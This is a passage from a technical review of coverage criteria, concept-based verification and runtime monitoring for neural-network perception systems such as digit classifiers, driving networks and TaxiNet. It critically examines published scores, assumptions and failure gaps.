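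The clown example is the clearest evidence that covering neurons one at a time is inadequate, because each neuron in it matches its concept by construction, yet the error depends on a combination of neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCT, a method based on combinatorial testing, in which testers try combinations of settings instead of one setting at a time. The number of combinations grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons that can each be on or off has about 2 million states for pairs and 1.3 billion for groups of three, many of which no real image could produce. Ren and colleagues left this criterion out of their study because of the computation it requires.

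Adversarial examples are widespread, which is another reason to doubt that covering each state once is enough. If the network handles some inputs in a section of a neuron's range correctly and others incorrectly, one correct answer from that section gives little assurance about the rest.

Adversarial examples are relevant to both explanations. If a layer's activations depended only on what people can see in an image, an invisible change to the image would change neither those activations nor the output. An adversarial image that looks unchanged therefore shows that some activations in every layer fail to match visible concepts. Coverage could still be useful if such failures pushed neurons into states that ordinary inputs don't reach. The comparison of noisy and erroneous texts suggests that the failures rarely do this, at least in language models.

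That comparison is weaker evidence about whether neurons match concepts, because Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over all the fragments of a text. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one word fragment out of 128 and 0 on the others has an average of 0.08, so a neuron that matched one word perfectly could look inactive. The fixed-test-set correlations and the experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues don't distinguish between the explanations either, since both explanations predict a poor result.

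Most of these studies also count adversarial examples as the faults to find. A driving network's more worrying faults may involve ordinary but rare scenes, such as a wheelchair user crossing at night, and coverage could be better or worse at finding those than at finding adversarial examples. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant errors in a network whose neurons they know to match concepts, some depending on one concept and others on two, and check which ones a test suite with full coverage finds.

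## Test coverage counted in extracted features

Berthier and colleagues measure coverage over a larger unit than the neuron. They count extracted features, which a statistical method finds in a layer without any concept labels. They argue that single neurons have no clear meaning of their own and that hidden features are the smallest units that do. They also state the correspondence assumption more openly than most researchers who work on coverage. If the extracted features reflect high-level behaviour that the network must capture, they reason, then a feature value that the tests rarely or never produce indicates an untested semantic assumption. This conclusion depends entirely on the features reflecting such behaviour, because the scores, like those for neuron coverage, can be computed whether or not the features mean anything.

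### From activations to probability tables

Berthier and colleagues tried the method on the small digit classifier of the first section. It takes four steps:

1. Extract features. The tester runs the training images through the network, records each layer's values just before the ReLU, and applies principal component analysis (directions of greatest variation) or independent component analysis (statistically independent directions). Either way, each feature is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons plus a constant.
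2. Cut each feature's range into intervals. These can have equal widths, hold equal numbers of training images, or end where few training images fall. The tester can also add an outer interval at each end, beyond every value that the training images produced.
3. Link the layers in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with arrows for what depends on what. Here each feature depends on all the features in the layer before it.
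4. Run the test suite and fill in the probabilities. A marginal probability is the share of tests that fall in an interval. A conditional probability is the same share among only those tests that produced a particular combination of intervals in the previous layer. The tester flags every probability below a small threshold ε.

A low marginal probability means the tests hardly ever produce a feature value. A low conditional probability means they hardly ever produce it together with a certain combination of earlier values. Conditional probabilities could in principle reveal that the tests are missing the red-nosed clown of the previous section. If two extracted features matched noses and redness, tests that showed noses and red things only separately would provide no data for the combination.

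### The two scores

Feature coverage treats each feature separately:

feature coverage = average over all features of (intervals with probability ≥ ε) / (all intervals of the feature)

Feature-dependence coverage uses the conditional tables, which exist for every layer except the first:

feature-dependence coverage = average over later features of (covered entries) / (all entries in the feature's table)

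An entry pairs one interval of the feature with one combination of intervals in the previous layer. It counts as covered if its conditional probability is at least ε, or if the feature interval's marginal probability is below ε. Berthier and colleagues chose the second condition so that a missed interval lowers only feature coverage. A suite can therefore score 100% for dependence while missing whole intervals, so they also multiply the two scores to get a combined one.

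Their worked example has three layers with two features each, and every feature has two intervals. Each of the four later features therefore has a table of 2 × 4 = 8 entries. The tests reach every interval, so feature coverage is 100%. The two tables in the second layer are full, but each of the two in the third layer has one entry with a probability of zero:

¼ × (2 × 8/8 + 2 × 7/8) = 15/16, or about 94%

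The missing sixteenth comes from two combinations that no test produced. The tester may have forgotten these situations, or they may be impossible in any real image, and the score is the same either way.

Adding images to a suite can lower its coverage, because an interval stops counting when its probability falls below the threshold ε. For example, if ε is 1% and one of a suite's ten images falls in an interval, that interval has a probability of 10% and counts. If the tester then adds 100 images that fall elsewhere, the probability drops to 0.9% and the interval no longer counts, although the image that reached it is still in the suite.

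### Searching for the missing values

Berthier and colleagues extended a program called DeepConcolic to raise the scores. The program picks an interval that no test has covered and finds the existing image whose feature value is closest to it. It then solves a set of linear constraints that approximate the network to find the smallest change to the image that would move the feature into the interval. The size of a change is measured by the most altered pixel. The program then runs the new image through the real network. It adds the image to the test suite if it is close enough to the original, and counts it as an adversarial example if the network also gives it a different label.

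Berthier and colleagues used two digit classifiers, one of which has an extra layer that keeps only the largest activation in each small patch. For each of the two criteria, they report 360 runs of up to 100 steps, starting from 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images. Between 10% and 60% of the steps produced a new test. The number of new tests was not correlated with the coverage reached. Coverage rose in jumps and often stayed level for long stretches, because an image that gets closer to an interval without entering it does not increase coverage.

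Such near misses were common. The linear constraints only approximate the network, so new images often fell outside the target interval, and some ended up further from it than the images they came from. Holding the layer's other features fixed brought new images closer to their targets overall, but did not noticeably increase the progress made in each step. It hardly helped in the network with the extra layer.

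Most adversarial examples appeared within the first 30 to 40 steps, mainly when the features had outer intervals, so pushing features beyond their training range looks like a reasonable way to find errors. But the experiments include no comparison runs without a coverage target.

Using principal or independent component analysis made no visible difference to the number of tests or the coverage. The two methods generally choose different directions in a layer, so they can't generally both match the same concepts. If the score were useful because the directions matched concepts, one might expect the choice of method to matter, although a score that changes in steps might not show a modest difference.

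Berthier and colleagues also compare a few altered images by eye. An image from an earlier search guided by neurons has scattered changes to single pixels, while the changes in their own images seem to pick out the parts of the digit that affect the targeted feature. This is weak evidence that the features have meaning, since any direction that weights many neurons together could produce broad changes. Repeating the search with random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues did for the images that most strongly activate a direction, would show whether the extracted features produce more meaningful changes than random directions do.

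*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the tool on a classifier of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One of its searches changes as few pixels as possible. In ten steps, it found four images that reached four missing intervals. Three differ from their originals in only 5 of 784 pixels, and the fourth in 14. A change to five pixels seems unlikely to test any assumption about shirts or shoes.

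### Scores that the tests cannot explain

Some reported scores are higher than the test images should allow. In the clothing example, the tool extracted three features from each of three layers and divided each feature into five intervals, for a total of 45. Of these, 18 are outer intervals, which lie beyond the range of the 10,000 training images that the tool used to extract the features. A new image of the same sort has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling beyond a given end of a feature's range, so 100 new images should on average reach fewer than one of the 18 outer intervals.

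Yet the tool reported that 100 randomly selected test images covered 39 of the 45 intervals, or 86.67%. Only 27 intervals are inner, so at least 12 of the covered ones must be outer. The tool then tried to reach the remaining six, which are exactly the outer intervals of the first layer. It seems to have counted all 12 outer intervals of the two later layers as covered from the start. If the images reached only the 27 inner intervals, the score should have been 60%.

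The conditional tables are the likely cause. When no test produces a certain combination of intervals, the table entries that depend on it have no data, and the formula doesn't define their values. The software seems to fill in a default, such as equal probabilities. The Bayesian network also treats the first layer's features as independent, so it gives some combinations that never occurred a probability above zero. Together, the default values and the independence assumption can make a later interval look exercised when no image has reached it.

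The dependence score has the same problem. The six later features have 3,750 table entries in total, and 100 images can fill at most 600. The rule about missed intervals counts another 1,500 entries as covered if the images reach all the inner intervals and none of the outer ones. That would give a score of at most 56%, but the tool reported 81.4%.

A later experiment shows the same pattern. In *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues report a starting coverage of 0.8095 for a suite of ten images, with nine features and seven intervals per feature. That is 51 of 63 intervals, but only 45 of the 63 lie within the training range. Even if the ten images covered all 45, six of the intervals counted as covered would remain unexplained.

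It is unclear how far this affects the 360 runs on digits. Many of those runs stopped early, some because the dependence score had reached 100% before every interval was reached. A default of this kind would make that more likely. It would also count the unseen combination of a nose and redness as covered, so the clown would be missed again. A tester can avoid the problem by counting the intervals and combinations that images reach, without using the Bayesian network.

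### Do the features match anything with a name?

Neither Berthier and colleagues (2021) nor Alshareef and colleagues compare an extracted feature with a named concept. Berthier and colleagues plot two features and colour each point by the digit in the image, but their method does not use these digit labels when it divides the features into intervals.

The 2021 paper assumes only that a layer's extracted features together reflect high-level behaviour, while the tutorial makes the stronger assumption that each extracted dimension captures a high-level feature the network has learned. The weaker assumption is easier to believe, but it isn't enough for feature coverage, which divides each feature separately and so requires each one to have its own meaning. Two features can together contain all the information about a digit's thickness and slant even if each feature mixes the two properties.

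*A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, for which good semantic coverage would mean testing various breeds, colours, sizes and postures. The thesis also suggests that hidden features "might represent abstract concepts such as edges, corners, or textures". But principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation, whether or not they correspond to breed or posture.

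Alshareef's thesis does relate the features to class labels, by adding a label node to the Bayesian network and using it to classify 10,000 handwritten digits. With five intervals per feature, the Bayesian network classified 82.9% of the digits correctly using three features per layer and 97.67% using five, almost matching the neural network's 97.78%. The Bayesian network's predictions depended only on the features of the deepest layer used, so five numbers, each placed in one of five intervals, were nearly enough to recover the digit.

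This is good evidence that one can decode the digit from the five features together, but it doesn't show that any single feature is selective, because the prediction uses all five at once. If the network is accurate, a layer near the output must also encode the label, so the result is little evidence about properties the label leaves out, such as thickness. Digits would suit a direct test, since a program can measure thickness and slant from the pixels. A tester could then check how well each feature tracks either property on new images.

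### Weighting features by importance

Alshareef and colleagues were concerned that the intervals a test suite missed might be the ones that matter most. They made 256 runs on two networks, one for clothing and one for small colour photographs. After up to 100 steps, 254 of the runs still had less than full coverage. Median coverage was around 87%, and the score did not measure how important the missing 13% was.

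Their solution is to replace the plain average with a weighted one:

weighted feature coverage = sum over all features of weight × (intervals with probability ≥ ε) / (all intervals of the feature)

The weights add up to 1. If a feature with a weight of 0.8 has half its intervals covered, and another with a weight of 0.2 has all its intervals covered, plain feature coverage is 75% but weighted coverage is 60%. The search for new tests also starts with the features that have the largest weights.

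To find a feature's weight, the tester moves the feature's value into a neighbouring interval for each training image and measures how much the Bayesian network's probabilities for those images change. The weights depend on which distance measure the tester uses. For nine features of a digit classifier in Alshareef's thesis, they ranged from 0.099 to 0.117 with one measure and from 0.080 to 0.154 with another. Equal weights would all be 0.111, so with the first measure the weighting hardly changes the score.

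A larger problem is that these weights describe the Bayesian network, while a tester needs to know what affects the neural network's output. Alshareef acknowledges that this calculation doesn't link the features to the network's decisions, and adds a check that shifts one feature at a time in the Bayesian classifier. Shifting some features changed many more predictions than shifting others, giving weights between 0.067 and 0.247 for six features of the digit classifier. But these predictions still come from the Bayesian approximation. Changing a feature inside the neural network, as in the ablation and patching experiments, would test more directly whether the network uses it.

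Alshareef and colleagues report that the weighted criteria reached higher coverage than the original ones, but the two scores use different scales, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a better suite. In one pair of runs on the clothing classifier, the original criterion led to 25 new tests, one adversarial example and two newly covered intervals, while the weighted one led to 27 new tests, three adversarial examples and three newly covered intervals. The weighted score rose by 5.6 percentage points, but three intervals would have added 4.8 points on the unweighted scale. The remaining advantage is one interval and two adversarial examples, which could easily be chance in a single pair of runs.

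### Gaps in the count

Even if the software counts correctly, a test suite can leave gaps in four ways. Feature coverage drops if the tests miss an interval, but not if a feature mixes several concepts, a concept has no extracted feature, or the extraction discards variation that affects the output.

The criterion is meant to reveal missed intervals, but the tester still has to work out what they mean. An outer interval might correspond to a rare and dangerous scene or to no possible photograph. Coverage also depends on how the tester divides each feature into intervals. In the tutorial's second example, a network recognises activities such as walking and sitting from a phone's motion sensors. Each feature has three intervals, and the middle one contains every training value. Two very different suites of ordinary recordings would therefore both cover one interval in three. Alshareef and colleagues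 also tried this division, which probably explains why they often saw coverage start at exactly 33% and not rise.

### Three values and four kinds of digit

A feature that mixes concepts causes a gap that the score can't show. Suppose a network's only extracted feature equals thickness minus slant, where thickness is 0 for a thin digit and 1 for a thick one, and slant is 0 for an upright digit and 1 for a slanted one:

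| Digit | Thickness | Slant | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, slanted | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Thin, upright | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thick, upright | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thick, slanted | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If each of the three values has its own interval, the first three kinds of digit cover the feature completely. Suppose the network classifies every thick, slanted 1 as a 7. The suite scores 100% without testing any of these digits, and adding one would not raise the score, so coverage does not guide a search toward them.

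Dependence coverage may not help either. The misread digit would pair a feature value of 0 with the label 7. A thin, upright 7 that the network classifies correctly produces the same pair, so a suite that contains one already covers that pair.

A second feature, equal to thickness plus slant, would expose the gap. Its value is 2 for thick, slanted digits and at most 1 for the others, so the suite would leave one interval empty. Whether the tester gets this feature depends on the training data. Suppose 40% of the training digits are thin and slanted, 40% thick and upright, 15% thin and upright, and 5% thick and slanted. If the layer's two neurons give thickness and slant, the first principal component is the difference between them. It accounts for 81% of the variance, so a tester might well keep only that component. The difference accounts for so much of the variance because thick, slanted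 digits are rare in training, so keeping only the difference hides the case that the network has had the least chance to learn.

### What the extraction leaves out

Some concepts have no extracted feature at all. Some people write a 7 with a short bar through the stem, and a network that has rarely seen one might misread it. Suppose such digits make up 1% of the training images, and the bar raises the activation along one direction by a fixed amount. A property present in a share *p* of the images produces variance proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0099 for the bar and 0.25 for a property that half the images have. To produce equal variance, the bar would need to change the activations about five times as much as the common property. With three features extracted per layer, the bar would probably not be one of them, and a test suite without any barred 7s could still have full coverage.

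Extracting more features makes such omissions less likely, but the conditional tables grow very quickly. With five intervals per feature, three features have 125 combinations, while ten have about 9.8 million. Berthier and colleagues note this growth and recommend keeping the number of features and intervals small, but doing so leaves out more concepts.

The extraction also discards variation that may not correspond to any concept. In the tutorial's clothing classifier, three features keep 16.60% of the variance in the first layer they describe, 18.60% in the second and 46.70% in the third. In the activity network, three features keep 61% to 76%, depending on the layer. Two images whose activations differ only in the discarded part have identical feature values, even if the network treats them differently.

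According to the tutorial, even a small share of the variance is enough for generating new tests. That is reasonable, because a search needs only some direction in which to change an image. A small share isn't enough for deciding when a suite is complete, because the discarded part can influence the output more than the part that remains. Suppose a layer has two independent directions, one with a variance of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.01, the other with a variance of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The first contributes 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to the variance of the output, and the second contributes 1. Principal component analysis would rank the first direction highest, and keeping only that direction would preserve 99% of the layer's variance but only 1% of the output's. Standardising the neurons beforehand changes the ranking, as it does for rescaled networks, but the ranking still ignores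 the outgoing weights.

A tester can measure part of this loss by rebuilding a layer's activations from the extracted features alone, passing them to the next layer and counting how many of the network's answers change. If many change, the features omit something the network uses. If few change, the features are adequate for most images in the sample but may still omit something rare, such as the bar on a 7. When only one image in 10,000 shows a barred 7, omitting the bar could change only one answer.

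## Concept-based requirements, proofs and run-time checks for perception systems

Safety requirements refer to concepts such as pedestrians, road bends and traffic cones, but the features extracted from a network come without names. A proof about a network needs conditions on numbers, and nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on a million pixel values. Several research groups instead train a small model to recognise the concept from a hidden layer's activations, then prove or check the requirement in terms of those activations. A proof about pedestrians therefore covers only those that the small model recognises.

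### A proof about road bends

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network from the carmaker Audi that turns a camera image into the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face there. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Their method has four steps:

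1. People label training images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. A small classifier learns to predict that label from the activations of a layer close to the output.
3. A solver searches for any list of activations in that layer for which the classifier answers "bends right" and the rest of the network suggests steering far left.
4. If no such list exists, the requirement holds for every image in which the classifier recognises a right-hand bend.

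The solver analyses only the last few layers, so the millions of neurons before them don't slow it down. But its search may include activations that no image produces. Suppose the layer has three neurons, *a*, *b* and *c*. The classifier outputs "bends right" when *a* − *b* is at least 0.5, and the steering output is *a* − *b* − *c*, where negative numbers mean left. If *c* can take any value, a large *c* turns the car left on a right-hand bend, and the proof fails. If *c* never exceeds 0.3, the steering output is at least 0.2 whenever the classifier outputs "bends right", and the proof succeeds.

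Cheng and colleagues took limits of this kind from the training images by recording each neuron's lowest and highest activation. A new image could exceed them, so the proof depends on a monitor that checks activations while the car is driving and warns if one falls outside the limits. Separate limits for each neuron were often too loose. For example, if two neurons always have nearly equal activations between 0 and 1, their separate ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. The researchers therefore sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

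Using images from a stretch of German motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, as long as the activations stay within the limits. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspected that the cause was a fault in the network. For another concept, traffic in the adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. They suggest that layers near the output discard information that isn't needed to compute it. If so, this method can't express a requirement about a concept that those layers discard, even though discarding it may be the fault that the requirement should rule out.

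The classifier must be correct on every training image, and the proof assumes it is also correct on every other image. Cheng and colleagues call this assumption "perfect generalization", but they don't report the road-bend classifier's accuracy on new images.

### The 500 missing frames

Suppose a car records 10,000 frames that show a pedestrian, and the classifier finds the pedestrian in 95% of them. A proof that the car brakes whenever the classifier finds a pedestrian covers those 9,500 frames but not the other 500. If the proof is valid and the activations stay within their limits, the car can fail to brake for a pedestrian only in those 500.

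The 500 are unlikely to be a random sample. The classifier and the rest of the network use the same activations, so both may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat who barely affects those activations. The monitor may not help either, because a layer that doesn't register the pedestrian produces much the same activations as for an empty road, and these are well within the limits.

For imperfect classifiers, Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image contains the concept and the classifier misses it. They conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on the images used to train the classifier. In this example, γ is 500 in a million, so the guarantee is 99.95%. The figure is so high mainly because 99% of the frames have no pedestrian. A classifier that never found any pedestrians would make the proof trivially valid, since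 there would be no case to check, and the guarantee would still be 99%. The share of pedestrian frames that the proof covers is far more informative, at 95% for the first classifier and 0% for the second.

Estimating that share requires new labelled images, and a perfect score on a few hundred is not enough. A classifier that misses 1% of pedestrians has about a 5% chance of finding all of them in 300 new images, and it would miss about 100 of the 10,000. The estimate also holds only if the new images resemble what the classifier will encounter on the road.

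An engineer can also set the classifier to report a pedestrian on weaker evidence, so that it misses fewer frames that contain one. The extra false alarms don't weaken the guarantee, because they only make the proof cover some frames it doesn't need to. But the solver then has to rule out failures over a larger set of activations, so the proof is more likely to fail.

### Rules over a few neurons

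Feature-Guided Analysis uses readable rules in place of the classifier. A typical rule is that a feature is present if one neuron's activation is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94. A decision tree finds these rules by splitting labelled images on one activation at a time. When a group contains only images with the feature, the conditions that led to it become a rule, so every rule is correct for all the training images it applies to.

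Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated the method on two new sets of images and listed the original results next to their own. The original study used TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway, and a detector of objects on roads. Precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule:

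| Network | Feature | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Centre line present | 93% | 100% |
| TaxiNet | No skid marks | 0% | 0% |
| Road object detector | Vehicle present | 91% | 59% |
| Road object detector | Pedestrian present | 70% | 35% |
| Digit classifier | Average of 14 features | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| Lymphoma classifier | Average of 6 features | 99.4% | 46.1% |

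The rule for "no skid marks" covered 60% of the relevant training images without a mistake but failed completely on new images. The pedestrian rule has 25 conditions and finds about a third of pedestrians. If it found the same share of the 10,000 pedestrian frames, a proof based on it would leave out 6,500 of them.

The new results look much better, but on an easier task. In the digit classifier, the features were single digits or groups of digits, which are closely tied to the network's output. For the lymphoma classifier, Formica and colleagues cut microscope images into small patches and kept those the published network classified with a score above 95%. They used the network's answers as the labels, so the rules show how to recover those answers from its hidden layers, not whether a layer matches what a pathologist would see.

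Rules for groups of digits had particularly low recall. The rule for digits with a straight line, defined as 1, 4 and 7, found 29% of them. A rule that found most of the 1s and no 4s or 7s would do about as well, so this result is poor evidence that the network has a feature for straight lines.

*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as present if any one of up to ten rules applies. Combining rules this way raised recall on new images by 25.76% for digits and 30.81% for lymphoma, while precision fell by less than 1%. Each image falls into only one group of the decision tree, so the rules' recalls add up. In an example from the paper, one rule finds 2,900 of 4,000 images with 31 false positives, and another finds the remaining 1,100 with 221. Together they find all 4,000, but precision drops from 98.9% for the first rule alone to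 94.1%. For a proof, the extra recall is worth the lost precision, because covering some frames unnecessarily is better than leaving out one that shows a pedestrian.

Rules can also describe activations associated with mistakes. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives such rules for TaxiNet, learned from 5,554 images. Used as a filter on 11,108 images, they rejected 1,983, or 18%. Such a filter can work without anyone knowing what the neurons represent, but a taxiing aircraft needs another way to find the centre line whenever the filter rejects an image.

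### Requirements written as captions

Labelling images for every concept takes time. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and the two lists are similar if the caption fits the picture. An engineer can therefore describe a concept in a few captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average their lists to get a direction *q* for the concept.

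To use these directions with another network, Mangal and colleagues learn a map that turns its last hidden layer h into an estimate of CLIP's list for the same picture, Mh + d. They can then state that wheels should be more strongly present than ears in anything the network calls a truck:

(Mh + d) · (q_wheels − q_ears) > 0

Here both directions have length 1. The condition and the last layer of the tested network are both linear in h, so a solver can check the condition in seconds.

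The network classifies photographs into ten classes with 96.73% accuracy. On test images, the map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's lists. Mangal and colleagues also found pictures for which the map fails to reproduce CLIP's result. CLIP correctly classified one of them as a plane, but classified the network's mapped activations as a ship. The network had also classified the picture as a ship, so here the map arguably did what a tester would want by conveying the network's mistake rather than CLIP's correct answer.

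They derived 522 comparisons like the one between wheels and ears from the labels in the image collection. For trucks, most of these held on nearly all the test pictures, except comparisons that involved text on the vehicle. Proving them was harder because the solver had to consider a whole box of activations around the images of a class. It found violations in the larger boxes, and smaller boxes gave smaller violations. In three of the boxes for trucks and cars, every comparison held, but each of those boxes contained only a single list of activations, so the proof established no more than running the network on that one image would.

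Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to activations that lie in the boxes but don't correspond to real images. Even a successful proof would depend on what CLIP treats as wheels, and CLIP's own match with human concepts needs evidence. The researchers check this match statistically and recommend leaving out concepts that CLIP represents poorly. For a driving network, those could well include rare concepts, such as wheelchair users at night.

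### Concepts in a car's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which each claim rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, recommends methods for producing such evidence. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) consider these methods insufficient for neural networks and propose adding the claim that a network uses the right concepts and relations. For example, a classifier of speed-limit signs must be able to tell digits apart.

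They tried to produce evidence for this from a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy. They attached a small detector to a hidden layer to locate the digit 3 on the signs, and scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as in Network Dissection. The best version reached 0.473, which means that regions of equal total area would share about 64% of that area. Without a preliminary round of training, the same detector scored only 0.094 on the same network and digit. A low score can therefore result from the detector, and even a high score would not establish that the network uses the digit.

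Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, extended the approach to large object detectors and to body parts. The thesis adds checks that irrelevant properties, such as a pedestrian's height, don't change how a layer represents a concept, and that similar concepts have similar directions. The last check needs some care because a concept's direction can differ considerably between training runs.

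Concept detectors can also check a network while it runs. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, start from rules such as "heads and limbs belong to a person". The network's output provides a score for "person" at each position in the image, and a small model on a hidden layer provides one for "arm". One of their formulas for how far the rule holds is

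truth = min(1, 1 − arm + person)

If the arm score is 0.9 and the person score is 0.2, the truth value is 0.3, and a monitor can raise an alarm because the network has detected an arm without a person. The monitor can use the scores directly. Converting them to yes or no first would discard how confident each one is, though the reported benefits of keeping them are only slight.

One study found that a single rule could reveal a substantial share of detection errors. The concept detector needs to be right only when the output is wrong, so even a mediocre one can be useful. But if a person in a dark coat scores 0.1 for both "arm" and "person", the rule's truth value is 1 and the monitor raises no alarm.

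### Monitors for unfamiliar activations

EASA, the European aviation regulator, defines the "operational design domain" of an AI component as the conditions under which it "is specifically designed to function as intended", including restrictions on environment, location and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and distinguishes three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether those conditions hold, the second detects inputs unlike the training data, and the third detects inputs on which a particular network is likely to fail.

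EASA's definition describes the world outside the network, so an aircraft can check its position and the weather without anyone knowing what the neurons represent. Dario and colleagues consider rules about neuron values opaque and uninformative about the safety of the whole system. Engineers have instead used activations mainly as statistical evidence that something is unusual.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes one such monitor. It groups training images by which neurons are on, merges the groups into 30 clusters, and records the range of each hidden activation within each cluster. The ranges for each cluster define a box, and during operation the monitor compares new activations with the 30 boxes. Several small boxes exclude many combinations of activations that no training image produced but that a single large box would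 include.

Range monitors can raise many false alarms. If the ranges come from 10,000 training images and a layer has 500 neurons that vary independently, about 5% of ordinary new images would exceed at least one neuron's recorded maximum. At 30 frames a second, that is more than one alarm every second. Neurons in a real layer vary together, which reduces the number of alarms. An engineer can reduce it further by widening the ranges, but wider ranges admit more unusual images, and if a proof relies on the monitor, the solver also has to cover the additional activations.

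Unfamiliar activations also don't reliably indicate wrong answers. Dario and colleagues cite work by Guerin and colleagues showing that networks handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. Other monitors therefore try to predict the errors themselves. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for 3D object detection, describes earlier systems that estimate a detector's accuracy on each frame from its internal features, but notes that such an estimate doesn't directly determine whether to raise an alarm.

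*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a detector misses a person while its internal features look normal. Its monitor uses a separate, broadly trained model. This second model may detect the person in the dark coat even if the detector's hidden layers contain no sign of a person, but only if it doesn't have the same weakness as the detector.

A monitor can also measure how close a camera image is to an example of what the requirement describes, such as a robot gripper holding an object. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) builds requirements from such distances between representations, which avoids training a detector for each concept. The paper acknowledges that closeness need not match the distinctions a requirement makes. A gripper that has just dropped a cup may look much like one that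 is holding it.

### A layer of named concepts

Searching a trained network for concepts may fail because the network never learned them in a usable form. Schwalbe and Schels therefore suggest retraining the network if necessary, so that a hidden layer provides a chosen set of concepts. A concept bottleneck model goes further by having a layer that consists entirely of scores for named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "crossing". Everything after that layer depends only on those scores, and a requirement can refer to them directly.

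The objection is that a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose training rewards the network for giving pedestrians a score close to 1. The network could give them 0.95 by day and 0.90 at night. A common measure of error, the negative logarithm of the score, is only about 0.05 higher at night, and the detector looks flawless to anyone who rounds the scores. But a later neuron that computes 20 × (score − 0.90) gets 1 by day and 0 at night, so the car can treat pedestrians differently in the dark even though "night" isn't one of the listed concepts. A tester who found no such concept in the layer might wrongly conclude that the time of day doesn't affect braking.

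Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on would remove this leak. It wouldn't stop the network from switching on an unrelated concept, such as "bicycle", whenever it is dark, although comparing the scores with the labels would expose many of these errors. Rounding also makes the choice of concepts more important. If the task depends on something missing from the list, the network has to do without it or encode it in the other scores, and training favors the encoding whenever the improvement in the output outweighs the added concept errors.

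Naming the scores also doesn't make them accurate on new images. A bottleneck that misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians leaves the same gap in a proof as a classifier added afterwards that misses just as many.

### Changing the scene instead

Testers can avoid these problems by varying concepts in the input and observing only the output. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with images on which a network obeys a rule, for example that a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. An image-editing model then changes something that should make no difference, such as the vehicle's colour. If the network now makes the car accelerate, the test has found a fault, whatever the hidden layers represent.

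An engineer supplies a tree of concepts to vary, with "colour" branching into "blue", "green" and so on. A second model compares the failing images with the originals and describes what changed, and the program uses these descriptions to choose more specific edits. In this way it found that teal vehicles caused failures, although teal wasn't in the tree.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network trained in a simulator, an experimental NASA rover, and a network that finds large rocks in pictures of Mars. For each feature, they made ten edits to each of 100 images. On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the condition in the rule, and 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. Even if every image that no longer met the condition had counted as a failure, those images would explain only 6.6 of the 16.3 percentage points. The 16.3% average leaves out several combinations of rule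 and feature for which the broadest edits caused no failures, so it overstates how often a typical edit finds a fault.

Some of the results for the driving network are striking:

| Rule | Edit | Share of tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate towards a close vehicle | Green vehicle | 39.7% |
| Don't accelerate towards a close vehicle | Truck | 10.5% |
| Don't accelerate towards a close vehicle | Green truck | 25.5% |
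| Don't steer left out of the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| Don't steer left out of the leftmost lane | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| Don't steer left out of the leftmost lane | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |

Changing the lighting and the pole together caused far more failures than changing either alone. A green truck caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general. So results for single concepts don't reliably predict results for combinations, as in the example of the red-nosed clown.

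The edits may also change more than the tester intends. When the editing model changed the whole background, the network broke the rule about the leftmost lane in about 90% of tests, perhaps partly because a redrawn street looks unlike the simulator images it was trained on. More limited edits by the same model caused far fewer failures, so the editing alone can't explain the result. A useful control would be to have the editing model redraw each image without changing any concept and count how often the network fails.

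The tests also depend on the list of concepts. Mozumder and colleagues describe their trees as a "limited convenience sample". Comparing images could add teal to the list because the editing model painted some vehicles teal, but it is much less likely to add wheelchair users if nobody asks the model to change the people in the picture.

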